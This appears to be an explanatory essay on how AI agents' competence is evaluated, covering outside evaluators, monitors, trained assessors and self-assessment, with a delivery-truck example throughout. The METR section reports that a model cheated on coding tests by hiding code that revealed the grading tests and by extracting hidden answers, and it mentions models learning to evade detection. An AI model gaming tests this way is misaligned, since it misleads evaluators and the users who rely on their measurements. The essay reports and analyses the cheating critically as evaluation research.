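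This doesn't refute OpenAI's claim, because there are only two cases and open-ended questions are harder than well-defined tasks. The original authors may also have preferred their own answers. But in both cases the engineering was completed and the results were rejected, so a developer that counted finished experiments would have reported a success both times.

### What an outside evaluator can add

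METR agreed with the conclusion of Anthropic's risk report but not with the case for it. The report's survey was small, its questions were too coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. The argument also left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating it completely. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

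A developer's verdict can be correct even when the evidence given for it is poor. Someone who read only Anthropic's report would have had trouble telling whether its verdict was correct. METR could tell because it had other evidence and no need to defend the report. It also expected Anthropic to revise the public version, so the review may have improved Anthropic's own evaluation.

Outside evaluators still have to choose a scoring rule, and that choice can matter more than their independence. METR (2026) published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR measures a model's "50% time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the test consisted of over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

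The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic software. For example, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that METR would use to mark its work. On another task, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR had to decide what to do with these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
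|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest. The upper end of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. According to Transformer, 11.3 hours puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, another Anthropic model. An estimate of 270 hours would apparently put it well ahead of both, though METR can't reliably measure horizons that long with its tasks.

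The rule for scoring cheating can reverse a verdict. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves four honestly, fails three honestly and cheats on the other three. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 57% if the evaluator leaves those tasks out. Anyone who requires a 50% success rate would reject the model under the first rule and accept it under the other two.

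How to score cheating depends on what the evaluator wants to know. A user who wants working code should count it as failure, because a program that passes the tests only by cheating is useless. Someone assessing how dangerous the model could be may underestimate it by doing the same, because a model that cheats might have been able to solve the task honestly. Excluding those attempts instead removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

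METR didn't treat any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It judged that the model was not far beyond the state of the art in software and research, based partly on the long-term trend and partly on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. This was reasonable in the circumstances, but it means the outside verdict depended partly on the developer's own measurements.

### Access, cost and independence

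For this evaluation, OpenAI gave METR access to the final model, a "railfree" version and the model's raw reasoning. It also answered questions about the model and told METR about incidents inside the company. Without that help, METR would have known much less about cheating and attempts to conceal it. But METR can't order a company to provide such access, and it warns that testing a model before release can't settle every question. If a later model misbehaves less visibly, it may have improved or learned to avoid detection. METR says that determining which would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

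Evaluation also gets more expensive as agents become more capable. To test whether an agent can do a week's work, someone has to design tasks of that length and measure how long they take a person. One skilled person would need about two years to do 100 such 40-hour tasks once each. Fixing faults in the tests, such as those researchers have found in coding benchmarks, would add to the cost.

Outside evaluators may not fully control what they publish. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post. The informal understanding was that they would check only for confidential information, and METR says it changed no conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR's earlier evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was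 subject to the same approval. METR tells readers not to treat the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation as robust formal oversight.

An outside evaluator that wants to test a company's next model also has a reason to stay on good terms with the company. There is little sign that this softened the GPT-5.6 Sol post, which, with OpenAI's approval, reported a record rate of cheating. With a favourable report, it would be harder to tell whether the evaluator had held anything back.

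Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reports that in September 2026 Anthropic promised to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access to internal systems and data comparable to its employees'. ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match this. Later that month, six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a White House accord covering internal controls and an external auditor, but the Associated Press reports that it is voluntary.

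Embedded evaluators could check figures that outsiders currently have to take on trust. In *AI is now building AI*, Raj says their job at Anthropic would include verifying safety practices, reporting incidents and monitoring key metrics. But access alone wouldn't give them the right to publish what they find, and a company that can end the arrangement has some power over them. An agreement that guaranteed their right to publish and their continued access would do more for their independence than working inside the company.

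Anthropic said that the software monitoring its own agents examined more than a billion agent decisions in August 2026 and blocked about one in 47,000. Such a low rate could mean that the agents behaved well or that the monitor missed a lot. An outside evaluator with full access could check by inspecting a random sample of the decisions that the monitor allowed. But even if the monitor missed as many harmful decisions as it blocked, a sample of 47,000 would contain only about one, so the evaluator would need software to do most of the reading.

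## A separate module or model as evaluator

Software can do that reading if one program does the task and another judges it. *What should an AI assessor optimise for?* (2025) calls the second program an assessor, an external system that predicts another system's scores. *PredictaBoard* (2025) formally defines the simplest form, which takes a task and returns the probability that the agent's output will be valid.

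Keeping the assessor separate from the planner has practical advantages. The truck's owner can test a new assessor on last year's deliveries, comparing its forecasts with what happened, without risking any new deliveries. If the forecasts are poor, the owner can retrain or replace the assessor without changing the planner. The assessor can also judge every run, including the many that no dispatcher has time to look at.

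The assessor does not need to share the agent's goal either. Designers can train it to minimise the Brier score, which does not reward optimism. If a run has a 60% chance of success, a forecast of 60% has an expected score of 0.24, while a forecast of 90% scores a worse 0.33. As with any evaluator, this works only if the assessor is rewarded for accuracy.

There are four main designs:

| Design | What it takes in | What it learns from | What it outputs |
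|---|---|---|---|
| Rule monitor | The agent's proposed or completed actions | Nothing; people write the rules | A veto, an alarm or a new ranking of the options |
| Trained assessor | Features of the task, and sometimes the run so far | Records of past successes and failures | A probability of success |
| Fresh instance of the same model | The task, and often the agent's work | Nothing beyond the agent's own training | A score or a written judgement |
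| Different model | The same as a fresh instance | Its own training, sometimes with added records | A score or a written judgement |

### Monitors that check rules

*S-Assess* (Wallace, 2005) describes a monitor that steps in just before an agent acts. The agent lists its possible actions and ranks them by preference. The monitor then makes a second ranking by checking each action against external rules. The software merges the two rankings, giving the rules priority and using the agent's preferences to decide whatever the rules leave open. For example, if an agent driving a truck ranks a shortcut across a closed bridge first, the monitor moves the detour to the top.

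Wallace puts this monitor inside the agent, where the agent can't withhold its intentions. An external monitor can check a plan in advance only if the agent reports it. Otherwise it can only observe the agent's actions and detect errors after they happen. But an external monitor can watch several agents at once and enforce rules on the whole group. Wallace calls the internal version "self-assessment", even though its rules come from outside the agent and may conflict with what the agent prefers.

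A rule monitor doesn't need to learn from past failures, so it can work from the first day. But someone has to write the rules, which is difficult when good behaviour is hard to put into words. Wallace gives the example of software that flies simulated military aircraft, where the best specification exists only in the minds of expert pilots. An agent can also obey every rule and still fail, as when a truck keeps to permitted roads but meets the gang.

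### Assessors trained on past results

José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues introduced the idea of a trained assessor in 2022. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), which he co-wrote, describes a more recent version. It defines 18 scales for what a question demands, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of natural science. A language model follows written instructions to rate each question on every scale, from 0 to 5 or more. A nineteenth number measures how hard the answer is to guess.

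The researchers did this for 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks and recorded which ones each of 15 language models got right. For each model, they trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to predict from the 19 numbers the probability that the model would answer a question correctly.

The scales can also explain a failure. Suppose a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, where an ability of 2 means that it solves half the questions at level 2. If a question demands levels 0, 4, 1 and 0 on those scales, the model will probably fail because its ability on the second scale is too low.

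The assessors' average AUROC was 0.84 on new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on new benchmarks. They were well calibrated in all three cases, with an average error of 1 to 4 percentage points. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the work, reports about 88% accuracy for GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. This figure may refer loosely to the AUROCs for those two models, which were 0.88 and 0.87 on familiar tasks. AUROC measures how well the assessor ranks questions by the model's chance of success, not the share of correct predictions. The 15 models are now old, and they were tested on single questions, where success is easier to predict than in a long series of actions.

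Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, built an assessor for agents that write code. It splits an agent's ability into the ability of its language model and that of its scaffold, the surrounding software that supplies tools and instructions:

P(success) = σ(model ability + scaffold ability − task difficulty)

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a probability. A model with ability 1.2 in a scaffold with ability 0.3 has a 69% chance of succeeding at a task of difficulty 0.7. In a worse scaffold, with ability −0.5, the same model has a 50% chance on that task. The abilities come from past results, and a second predictor estimates the difficulty of a new task from its description and related files.

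On new tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real faults in Python projects, this assessor had an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.72 for always forecasting the agent's average success rate. But it had access to the reference solution and the tests, which a user wouldn't have before delegating the task. With only the problem statement, a version of the assessor scored 0.79. On benchmarks that were missing from its training data, scores were between 0.67 and 0.74. The assessor can't forecast the success of a language model it has no records of, which is a serious limitation because companies release new models every few months.

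Some assessors also need examples of failure. *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* (2023) warns that these may be hard or impossible to collect in real use. The truck's owner could simulate captures instead, but any mistakes in the simulation would then carry over into the assessor.

### Watching a run in progress

An assessor can also evaluate a run while it is in progress. *EarlyEval* (2026) uses one predictor for success and another for failure, both trained on partial runs. If neither is confident, the agent continues.

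High scores for this kind of assessor can be misleading, as *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) shows. In its example, an agent tries two coding tasks ten times each, and solves the first task nine times and the second once. An assessor that forecasts a 90% chance of success for every attempt at the first task and 10% for every attempt at the second has an AUROC of 0.90 over all 20 runs, even though it hasn't looked at any of them. Within each task its AUROC is 0.5, because it gives every attempt the same forecast.

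In one collection of 67,074 runs by an agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, predictors that had seen up to twenty turns were no better than chance at distinguishing successful from failed attempts at the same task. With older Llama 3 models, the within-task AUROC was 0.54 after five turns, and 0.65 among the runs still going after twenty. In replays of recorded runs under a fixed computing budget, stopping doubtful runs early helped only once the within-task AUROC reached about 0.84 to 0.93. Forecasts of task difficulty were still useful for deciding which tasks to attempt, but such an assessor probably shouldn't be relied on to decide when to stop a run.

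In *Divergent Paths*, Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) had much more success within tasks. Their assessor converts each action and each response from the environment into a list of numbers, then condenses the whole run into a single point. It checks whether that point is closer to the average of past successes or of past failures on the same task. With about 33 past runs of each task, its AUROC was between 0.78 and 0.95. They left out the agent's written reasoning because it added nothing useful, which is encouraging for an assessor that has to judge from outside.

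The two results are compatible. Gill and colleagues' figures are for complete runs, and their assessor needs known successes and failures on the task it is judging. They also report confident forecasts well before the end of a run, so early signs of failure may be easier to recognise when there are earlier attempts to compare with. Such an assessor would suit a truck that drives the same route every night, but not one on its first trip through a new town.

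### Another instance, or another model

The quickest evaluator to build is a fresh instance of the agent's own model. It receives the task and perhaps the finished work, but not the agent's earlier steps, so it has less reason to accept an assumption the agent made along the way. But it has the same training, so it will probably share the agent's gaps in knowledge, and it may favour work that resembles its own.

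A separate model can receive the same input as the agent, may contain information the agent lacks, and can be much smaller. *100 instances is all you need* (2024) describes earlier work in which a small external model could reject almost half of the inputs a larger model would have failed on, before the larger model ran. Using a large language model to judge every step is expensive, and Gill and colleagues warn that the judge can introduce the same kinds of failure as the system it evaluates.

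### MetaCogAgent

*MetaCogAgent* (Wang and Shu, 2026) combines an agent's stated confidence with a record of its results. Its three agents specialise in reasoning, retrieving information and coding. All three use GPT-4, an old OpenAI model, with different instructions. A dispatcher assigns tasks to the agents in turn, regardless of content.

Before starting a task, the agent rates its confidence from 0 to 100. Its self-assessment unit looks up the agent's success rate on that type of task and combines the two, with both expressed as fractions:

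score = 0.6 × stated confidence + 0.4 × past success rate

If the score is at least 0.5, the agent does the task. Otherwise the other agents calculate their own scores, and the one with the highest score takes over if that score is at least 0.5. If no agent reaches 0.5, all three attempt the task and the system takes a vote weighted by their scores.

In one example, the coding agent receives a task that combines programming with probability theory. Its stated confidence is 0.45 and its success rate on such tasks is 0.27, so its score is 0.38. The reasoning agent scores 0.72 and the retrieval agent 0.21, so the task goes to the reasoning agent, which solves it.

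When the two signals differ by more than 0.3, the system becomes more cautious and raises the threshold by a fifth of the difference. An agent with a stated confidence of 0.8 and a success rate of 0.2 scores 0.56. That would normally be enough, but the disagreement raises the threshold to 0.62, so the agent passes the task on. After each task, the system moves the recorded success rate a tenth of the way towards 1 for a success or 0 for a failure. One failure would lower a rate of 0.27 to about 0.24.

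Wang and Shu tested the system on 700 tasks that GPT-4 had written and two people had checked. There were 120 in each of five areas (logic, knowledge retrieval, coding, mathematics and common sense) and 100 that combined several areas. These were the main results:

| Method | Accuracy | Reported model calls |
|---|---|---|
| One GPT-4 instance | 65.3% | 700 |
| Three agents taking turns | 61.8% | 700 |
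| AutoGen, in which agents work by conversation | 73.7% | 1,456 |
| All three agents vote on every task | 77.1% | 2,100 |
| MetaCogAgent | 82.4% | 1,382 |

MetaCogAgent handed off 31% of the tasks, including 10.5% of the easy ones, 41.5% of the hard ones and 63% of those that combined areas. It handed off tasks that ended with a correct answer 84% of the time. The expected calibration error was 0.087 overall but 0.132 on hard tasks, where a good forecast matters most. Accuracy fell to 75.6% when the researchers replaced the self-assessment with a fixed confidence, and to 78.1% when they removed only the stated confidence.

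These results need independent replication. The reported number of calls is too low for the procedure that Wang and Shu describe. One self-assessment and one attempt per task would take 1,400 calls. Asking the two other agents about each of the 218 tasks passed on would bring the total to 1,836, not counting the calls that classify tasks by type. The claim that the system needs fewer calls than AutoGen is therefore doubtful.

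One accuracy figure is also puzzling. Accuracy was 77.3% when the researchers stopped agents from passing tasks on, but by their description the agents were then doing whatever task came to them in turn, and that arrangement scored 61.8% in the main comparison. Their discussion of the threshold also contradicts their algorithm. They write that a low threshold makes agents pass on too many tasks, but under the algorithm it should make them pass on fewer. Wang and Shu acknowledge that all the results come from a single run.

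The design still shows how small the difference between a module and an agent can be. Each self-assessment unit sits inside an agent, and the stated confidence comes from the agent's own model. When a task goes out to the other agents, each one rates only itself. The past success rate, however, is a number that ordinary code could store anywhere. If the designers moved the unit into a separate program with the same inputs, its verdicts would stay the same, but an outsider would find it easier to test or replace. The independence of an assessor's verdicts therefore depends on where its information comes from, and has little to do with whether the assessor is called "separate".

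### When agent and assessor miss the same failures

Suppose an agent fails 100 times and doesn't detect 60 of those failures. The owner adds an assessor that also misses 60% of failures. If the assessor's mistakes are independent of the agent's, it misses 60% of the 60 failures the agent missed, so 36 go undetected. If the assessor tends to miss the same failures as the agent, and misses 90% of those 60, then 54 go undetected.

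Both assessors can have the same overall miss rate. The second would miss 54 of the 60 failures that the agent missed and 6 of the 40 that the agent noticed, or 60 in total. Anyone who tested each assessor on its own would consider them equally good, even though the first catches 24 of the failures the agent missed and the second only 6. An assessor with a 70% miss rate would leave 42 of those failures unnoticed if its mistakes were independent of the agent's, which is still fewer than the second assessor's 54.

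Independence has a drawback, because false alarms also overlap less. If the agent and the assessor each wrongly flag 10% of successful runs, and do so independently, a dispatcher who cancels a run whenever either raises an alarm would cancel 19% of the successful runs.

Agents and assessors often share a maker or training data, so their mistakes are likely to overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they agree more if they come from the same company. Choosing an assessor from a different maker may not be enough to avoid shared mistakes, since *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found strongly correlated forecasting errors across three makers.

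Measuring the overlap directly, by collecting failures that the agent missed and counting how many the assessor catches, is safer. With 20 such failures, the independent assessor above would catch about 8 and the overlapping one about 2. To find these failures, someone has to check a random sample of runs, including runs that neither program flagged.

The owner can also give the assessor different evidence. A rule monitor has no training data in common with the agent, and an assessor trained on real outcomes can learn that the agent fails at a type of task even when it sounds confident. This protection weakens if a model similar to the agent decides what counts as a success. In MetaCogAgent, GPT-4 marks the open-ended answers, so if it made the same mistake as the agents, it would record that mistake as a success. Similarly, a faulty roadside sensor would mislead both the truck and any assessor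 that relied on it.

### Who assesses the assessor?

An assessor can be incompetent too, so someone has to evaluate it, and that evaluator may seem to need its own evaluator. Wallace proposes making the monitor's rules easier to understand than the agent, since otherwise writing them would introduce the same kinds of error as building the agent did. For example, a person can check a list of closed bridges without understanding how the truck plans its route. But this doesn't help much when one language model judges another, because neither is easy to inspect.

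For trained assessors, the chain of evaluators can end with observed results. Checking whether the doughnuts arrived doesn't require a third program, and a few hundred deliveries are enough to check a set of forecasts. In CSIRO's design pattern, developers upgrade the evaluator in light of its results as routine maintenance. However, the check is only reliable for conditions like those in the records, as the drop in AUROC from 0.84 to 0.75 on new benchmarks shows.

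Acting on an accurate evaluator's predictions can still make an agent perform worse. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on 7,636 steps from agents' runs, labelled by whether the run succeeded. Its AUROC was 0.94 on steps from 21 tasks not used in training, though part of that score may reflect how hard each task was. When the model predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. On a question-answering benchmark, undoing actions cut the success rate of an agent built on MiniMax-M2.1 from 64% to 38%, while an agent built on GLM-4.7 stayed at 70%.

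Vasudev and colleagues explain the difference with a simple sum. If f is the agent's failure rate without help, r the share of those failures that intervention rescues, and d the share of successes that it spoils, then

change in success rate = f × r − (1 − f) × d.

They propose estimating all three in a pilot of 50 tasks, run with and without the assessor. In a simulated household, an agent built on Qwen-3-8B failed about 89% of the time. Intervention rescued 12% of the failures and spoiled 56% of the successes, a net gain of about 4.5 percentage points. In the full test of 202 tasks, adding warnings raised the success rate by 2.8 points. If the agent had failed only 40% of the time, the same rates of rescue and spoiling would have lowered the success rate by about 29 points.

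A pilot like this avoids much of the regress, because the owner only has to establish whether the agent does better with the assessor, not how competent the assessor is. But 50 tasks give a rough answer. At a failure rate of 89%, the agent succeeds at only five or six of them in each pass, so the estimate of how many successes the assessor turns into failures depends on very few runs.

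## The agent as its own evaluator

Before the truck's first trip through a new town, an assessor has no past runs there to learn from, and the dispatcher has never seen the truck drive those roads. But the truck's software has already loaded the map, made a plan and estimated where the gang might be. Before anyone else has looked at the task, it can simulate the plan a thousand times and report how often the truck arrives.

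People who favour self-assessment start by pointing out that an agent is present at every decision it makes, including those made when nobody is watching. It also produces most of the evidence for an evaluation. To choose a route, planning software has to predict what might happen on each road and how likely it is, and an evaluator needs the same predictions. An outside body would have to copy the plan, the model of the gang and the current sensor readings, and keep the copy up to date while the truck moves.

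*A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* adds an argument from engineering. Engineers designing a bridge calculate how much more weight it can carry than they expect it to bear, and they want a bigger margin if they are unsure about the traffic. Israelsen and colleagues want agents to make a similar calculation before each task. They think designers could add it to many existing planners without disrupting them, because the planners already produce the necessary statistics.

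None of this requires the agent to know anything secret. Its advantage is that it has the data already.

### Deciding what to learn next

Some agents may also need to assess their own competence in order to train. Liu and van der Schaar (2025), in *Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning*, argue this for language-model agents that learn new skills with little supervision. Suppose such an agent solves 5% of one kind of task, 50% of another and 98% of a third. It would have hardly any successes to learn from on the first kind and little left to learn on the third, so it should probably practise the second. To make that choice, it needs to estimate its competence at each kind of task and update the estimates as it learns.

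Liu and van der Schaar use "metacognition" to mean monitoring and directing one's own learning. This includes knowing what one can do and which ways of learning work, planning what to practise, and checking whether the practice helped. In most self-improving agents, people design this process in advance and the agent follows it, which Liu and van der Schaar call "extrinsic" metacognition. They call it "intrinsic" when the agent makes the decisions.

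They expect fixed processes to fail when the subject changes or the agent's abilities grow. A system that trains a model on its own correct solutions to reasoning problems needs a way to tell which solutions are correct, and another field may not have one. A training rule that suits a weak agent may also do little for a strong one, just as an athlete new to a sport can improve through simple corrections but an advanced one needs training that adapts to their particular weaknesses.

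Liu and van der Schaar's best evidence is Voyager, a 2023 agent that plays the video game Minecraft. It keeps a library of skills written as code and proposes its own next task based on what it can already do. Voyager outperformed versions that followed other training plans, including one designed by experts. However, people had decided in advance how it learned each skill, and Liu and van der Schaar call their observations preliminary. Minecraft also suits self-assessment because the agent can count the items it has crafted.

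Song and colleagues (2024) found that self-improvement stalls when an agent's ability to solve tasks outgrows its ability to check its solutions. Liu and van der Schaar use this as evidence against fixed training processes, but it seems to be at least as much of a problem for an agent that evaluates itself, since its ability to evaluate is what falls behind. They accept that language models often misjudge their own abilities, and that an agent left entirely to itself could get stuck or drift away from what people value. They therefore favour sharing the job between people and the agent. For example, people could set the goals and limits while the agent manages its learning within them.

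This is a good argument for letting agents assess themselves during training, but a weaker one for relying on their assessments when delegating. A dispatcher who relies on an agent's misjudgement of its own skill may lose a truck, whereas an agent that makes the same misjudgement when choosing what to practise wastes some training time.

### Factorized Machine Self-Confidence

Israelsen and colleagues have developed the most detailed method for planning agents like the truck, which they call Factorized Machine Self-Confidence. It builds on the Markov decision process that the truck uses to plan. This has four parts:

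- the states, such as where the truck and the gang are;
- the actions, such as turning left;
- the probability that a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state;
- the reward for each step.

"Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the truck got there. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. A program called a solver looks for the policy with the highest expected value of

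r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, gives later rewards less weight. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1,000 ten steps from now counts as about 349.

Any of these parts can be wrong while the others are fine. The rewards may misrepresent what the dispatcher wants, the probabilities may not fit the real gang, or the solver may run out of time and return a poor policy. Even a perfect policy can't help much if the gang controls the only bridge. The method therefore divides self-confidence into five factors:

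| Factor | Question | What would lower it for the truck | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment with user intent | Did the agent turn the user's wishes into the right task? | Software has to guess the rewards from the dispatcher's ambiguous instructions | Proposals only |
| Model validity | Does the agent's model fit the real world? | The gang keeps moving in ways the model rated as unlikely | Proposed tests; a partial version in use during tasks |
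| Solver quality | Is the plan good enough, given the model? | Too little computing time for a large map | Implemented |
| Expected outcome | How do the likely results compare with the standard? | Few escape routes or a tight deadline | Implemented |
| Past experience | How did this agent, or a similar one, do on similar tasks? | Earlier captures on the same roads | Proposals only |

Hutchins and colleagues coined the term "machine self-confidence" for a system in which experts entered the confidence values by hand. Israelsen and colleagues want the agent to calculate these values for each new task, and have so far done this for solver quality and expected outcome.

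### Scoring the expected outcome

To score the expected outcome, the agent simulates its plan many times and compares the results with the standard. Suppose the standard is delivery within 30 minutes. In 60% of the simulated runs, the truck arrives with 5 minutes to spare. In 30% it has 2 minutes to spare, and in the other 10% it makes a long detour around the gang and arrives 20 minutes late.

Let U be the average gain above the standard, counting late runs as zero, and L the average shortfall below it, counting punctual runs as zero:

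U = 0.6 × 5 + 0.3 × 2 = 3.6 minutes

L = 0.1 × 20 = 2.0 minutes

The ratio U/L is 1.8. A ratio above 1 means that the gains outweigh the shortfalls, but it can be anything from zero to infinity, which makes it awkward to report. Israelsen and colleagues convert it to a scale from −1 to 1 with a logistic function:

I = 2 / (1 + e^(−log(U/L))) − 1

Since e^(−log(U/L)) is just L/U, this simplifies to

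I = (U − L) / (U + L).

For the truck, I = 1.6/5.6, or about 0.29. The score ranges from −1, when the agent expects never to beat the standard, to 1, when it expects never to miss it. At 0, its expected gains and shortfalls are equal.

Suppose the dispatcher tightens the standard to 27 minutes. The three results become 2 minutes to spare, 1 minute late and 23 minutes late, so U falls to 1.2 and L rises to 2.6. The score drops to −0.37, although the truck, the roads and the gang are the same.

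Suppose instead that the standard stays at 30 minutes but the agent underestimates the gang. It believes the three results have probabilities of 0.65, 0.33 and 0.02. Using the same formula, it now reports 0.81.

| Case | Chance of meeting the standard | U | L | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes, correct probabilities | 90% | 3.6 | 2.0 | 0.29 |
| 27 minutes, correct probabilities | 60% | 1.2 | 2.6 | −0.37 |
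| 30 minutes, wrong probabilities | 98% according to the agent; really 90% | 3.91 | 0.4 | 0.81 |

The score therefore depends on who sets the standard, and any error in the agent's model of the world carries over into the score. An outside standard doesn't prevent the error in the last row.

U − L is the average number of minutes to spare, so the sign of the score shows only whether the truck beats the standard on average. The score is also not a probability. With the 27-minute standard, the truck is more likely than not to be on time, but the score is negative because the late runs are so late.

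Very different deliveries can get the same score. A truck that is 1 minute late nine times out of ten and 16.2 minutes early the other time has U = 1.62 and L = 0.9, so it also scores 0.29. A dispatcher with an impatient customer would much prefer the truck that is on time in 90% of runs. Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity and describe several alternatives. One ignores the size of the gains and shortfalls and uses only their probabilities, which gives 0.8 for the punctual truck and −0.8 for the other. But this version can't distinguish a truck that is 1 minute late from one that is 20 minutes late, so the dispatcher would benefit from seeing both scores.

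Captures raise another problem, because a stolen load of doughnuts has no arrival time. Israelsen and colleagues suggest giving it an arbitrarily large one. If the worst 10% of runs ended in capture and the designers counted each as 200 minutes late, L would be 20 and the score −0.69. If they counted each as 20 minutes late, the score would be 0.29 again. The dispatcher should choose this number, since the verdict can depend on it.

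In their own simulations, Israelsen and colleagues scored total reward instead of minutes. They set the standard at zero, so a truck earning 1,000 for arriving and losing 100 per step has to arrive within ten steps to break even. In 10,000 simulated runs on a typical map, the gang caught the truck slightly more often than the truck arrived, so the score was negative. The truck was using the best policy for its model and rewards, so the low score reflected the difficulty of the task. On three other maps, the score rose as the truck got more ways to escape.

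### Checking the plan

A low outcome score can also mean that the planner produced a poor plan. Israelsen and colleagues took the map with the most escape routes and stopped the solver before it had finished. The resulting plan scored −1. The forecast was correct for that plan, but a dispatcher who cancelled the run because of it would have wrongly blamed the roads when the solver only needed more time.

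Ideally, the solver-quality score would compare the agent's plan with the best possible one, but if the agent could find the best plan, it would use it. Israelsen and colleagues therefore compare it with a "trusted" solver, which is slower and uses more computing power than the truck has on board. They ran this solver on 341 randomly generated road networks, then trained one neural network to predict its average reward and another to predict the uncertainty in that reward, both from features of the task such as the number of intersections.

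Once deployed, the truck simulates its own plan and compares the rewards with those predicted for the trusted solver. A score of 1 means the two are equally good, 0 that the truck's plan is much worse, and 2 that it is much better. The score depends on how little the two sets of rewards overlap and how big the gap between them is compared with the whole range of rewards. If rewards on other tasks run from −1,000 to 1,000, a difference of 1 is negligible even if it is perfectly consistent.

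Israelsen and colleagues tested the score with planners that look different numbers of moves ahead. On a map with 13 intersections, planners that looked 6 to 10 moves ahead did about as well as the trusted solver, which looked 9 ahead. On a map with 45 intersections, the trusted solver looked 25 ahead, and planners that looked only 7 or 10 ahead did very badly. A truck whose planner works well in a village may therefore need a warning before it enters a town, even if its software and hardware are working properly.

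Looking further ahead didn't always help. On the larger map, a planner that looked one move ahead scored 0.83, and those that looked 4 to 19 moves ahead appear to have done worse. Israelsen and colleagues suggest that the planners with the longer view detected enough danger to make the truck hesitate, so it lost time. Assuming that more computing always makes an agent more competent would have led to the wrong ranking.

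The comparison can't detect errors in the truck's model of the gang, because the trusted solver uses the same model. If that model is wrong, both planners can produce plans that are excellent according to the model but unsuited to the real gang.

### What the other factors would add

The model validity factor could expose the false score of 0.81. The truck would keep a log of its runs and calculate how likely that log would be if its model were right. Suppose the model predicts that 2% of runs will be late, but 5 of the first 50 are. If the model were right, five or more late runs would occur in only about one of every 300 sets of 50 runs. Standard statistical tests can do this for simple models, but the complicated simulators and neural networks in many newer agents are harder to test. The truck also can't run the test on its first trip through a new town, because it has no log there yet.

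Alignment with user intent is harder still. Israelsen and colleagues divide it into correctness and coverage. Correctness means that the agent's rewards rank results as the user would, and researchers have some ways to test that. Coverage means that the model includes everything the user cares about. If the dispatcher wants undamaged doughnuts but the model doesn't record damage, no choice of rewards will make the truck drive gently over potholes. Israelsen and colleagues know of no method for measuring coverage.

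Past experience could supply information that the designers never had. In one example, fuel becomes expensive, so the gang gives up chases early or waits in ambush where escape is difficult. The truck's model includes neither habit, but another company's trucks may already have encountered them. A record of those runs could lower the truck's confidence before it makes the same mistake.

The factors also depend on each other. The outcome score means little if the plan is poor, and neither implemented score is reliable if the model is wrong. Israelsen and colleagues suggest reporting all the factors, or using the lowest as a summary. Using the lowest would be cautious, but the designers would first have to put the scores on a common scale, since one runs from −1 to 1 and the other from 0 to 2.

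With only two factors implemented, even the lowest score can be far too high. Because the truck lacks information about the gang, it drives into danger and is confident about doing so. Israelsen and colleagues compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who are bad at something overestimate how good they are at it. They concede that an agent can, at best, detect only what its designers built it to look for.

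### Reassessing during the task

An agent's forecast of its own competence can go out of date as soon as the agent starts the task. *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* gives the example of robots that carry supplies through a disaster area, where falling debris can block a route that was clear at the start. The paper explains how a robot can detect surprises and reassess its competence only when one occurs.

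Before it leaves, the robot simulates its plan and calculates a first confidence score. It also saves what it expects to observe at each step, such as the number of craters within range of its sensors. During the task, it compares each observation with the saved prediction by calculating a "surprise index". This index is the total probability of all outcomes predicted to be less likely than the observed one, so a low value means a big surprise.

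For example, suppose the model gives these probabilities for the number of craters in view at a certain step:

| Craters in view | Probability | Surprise index if observed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 40% |
| 1 | 30% | 10% |
| 2 | 8% | 2% |
| 3 | 2% | 0% |

With the paper's threshold of 5%, the robot continues if it observes at most one crater. If it observes two or three, it runs new simulations from its current position, saves the new predictions and reports a new score. When it monitors several things at once, it uses the most surprising one to decide whether to rerun the simulations.

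The rate of false alarms differs from the threshold. Even if the model in this example is exactly right, two or three craters will be in view 10% of the time, and the robot will reassess each time. That wastes some computation but does no other harm.

The paper tested the method on a simulated robot that could deliver cargo to any of three destinations. Craters could break the robot, and dust interfered with its sensors and movement. In the first condition, the robot chose a destination at random. In the second, it chose the one with the highest confidence score at the start. In the third, it chose the same way but could also switch destinations after a surprise. Each condition had 100 attempts with fixed obstacles and 100 in which the obstacles moved after ten steps without the robot's knowledge.

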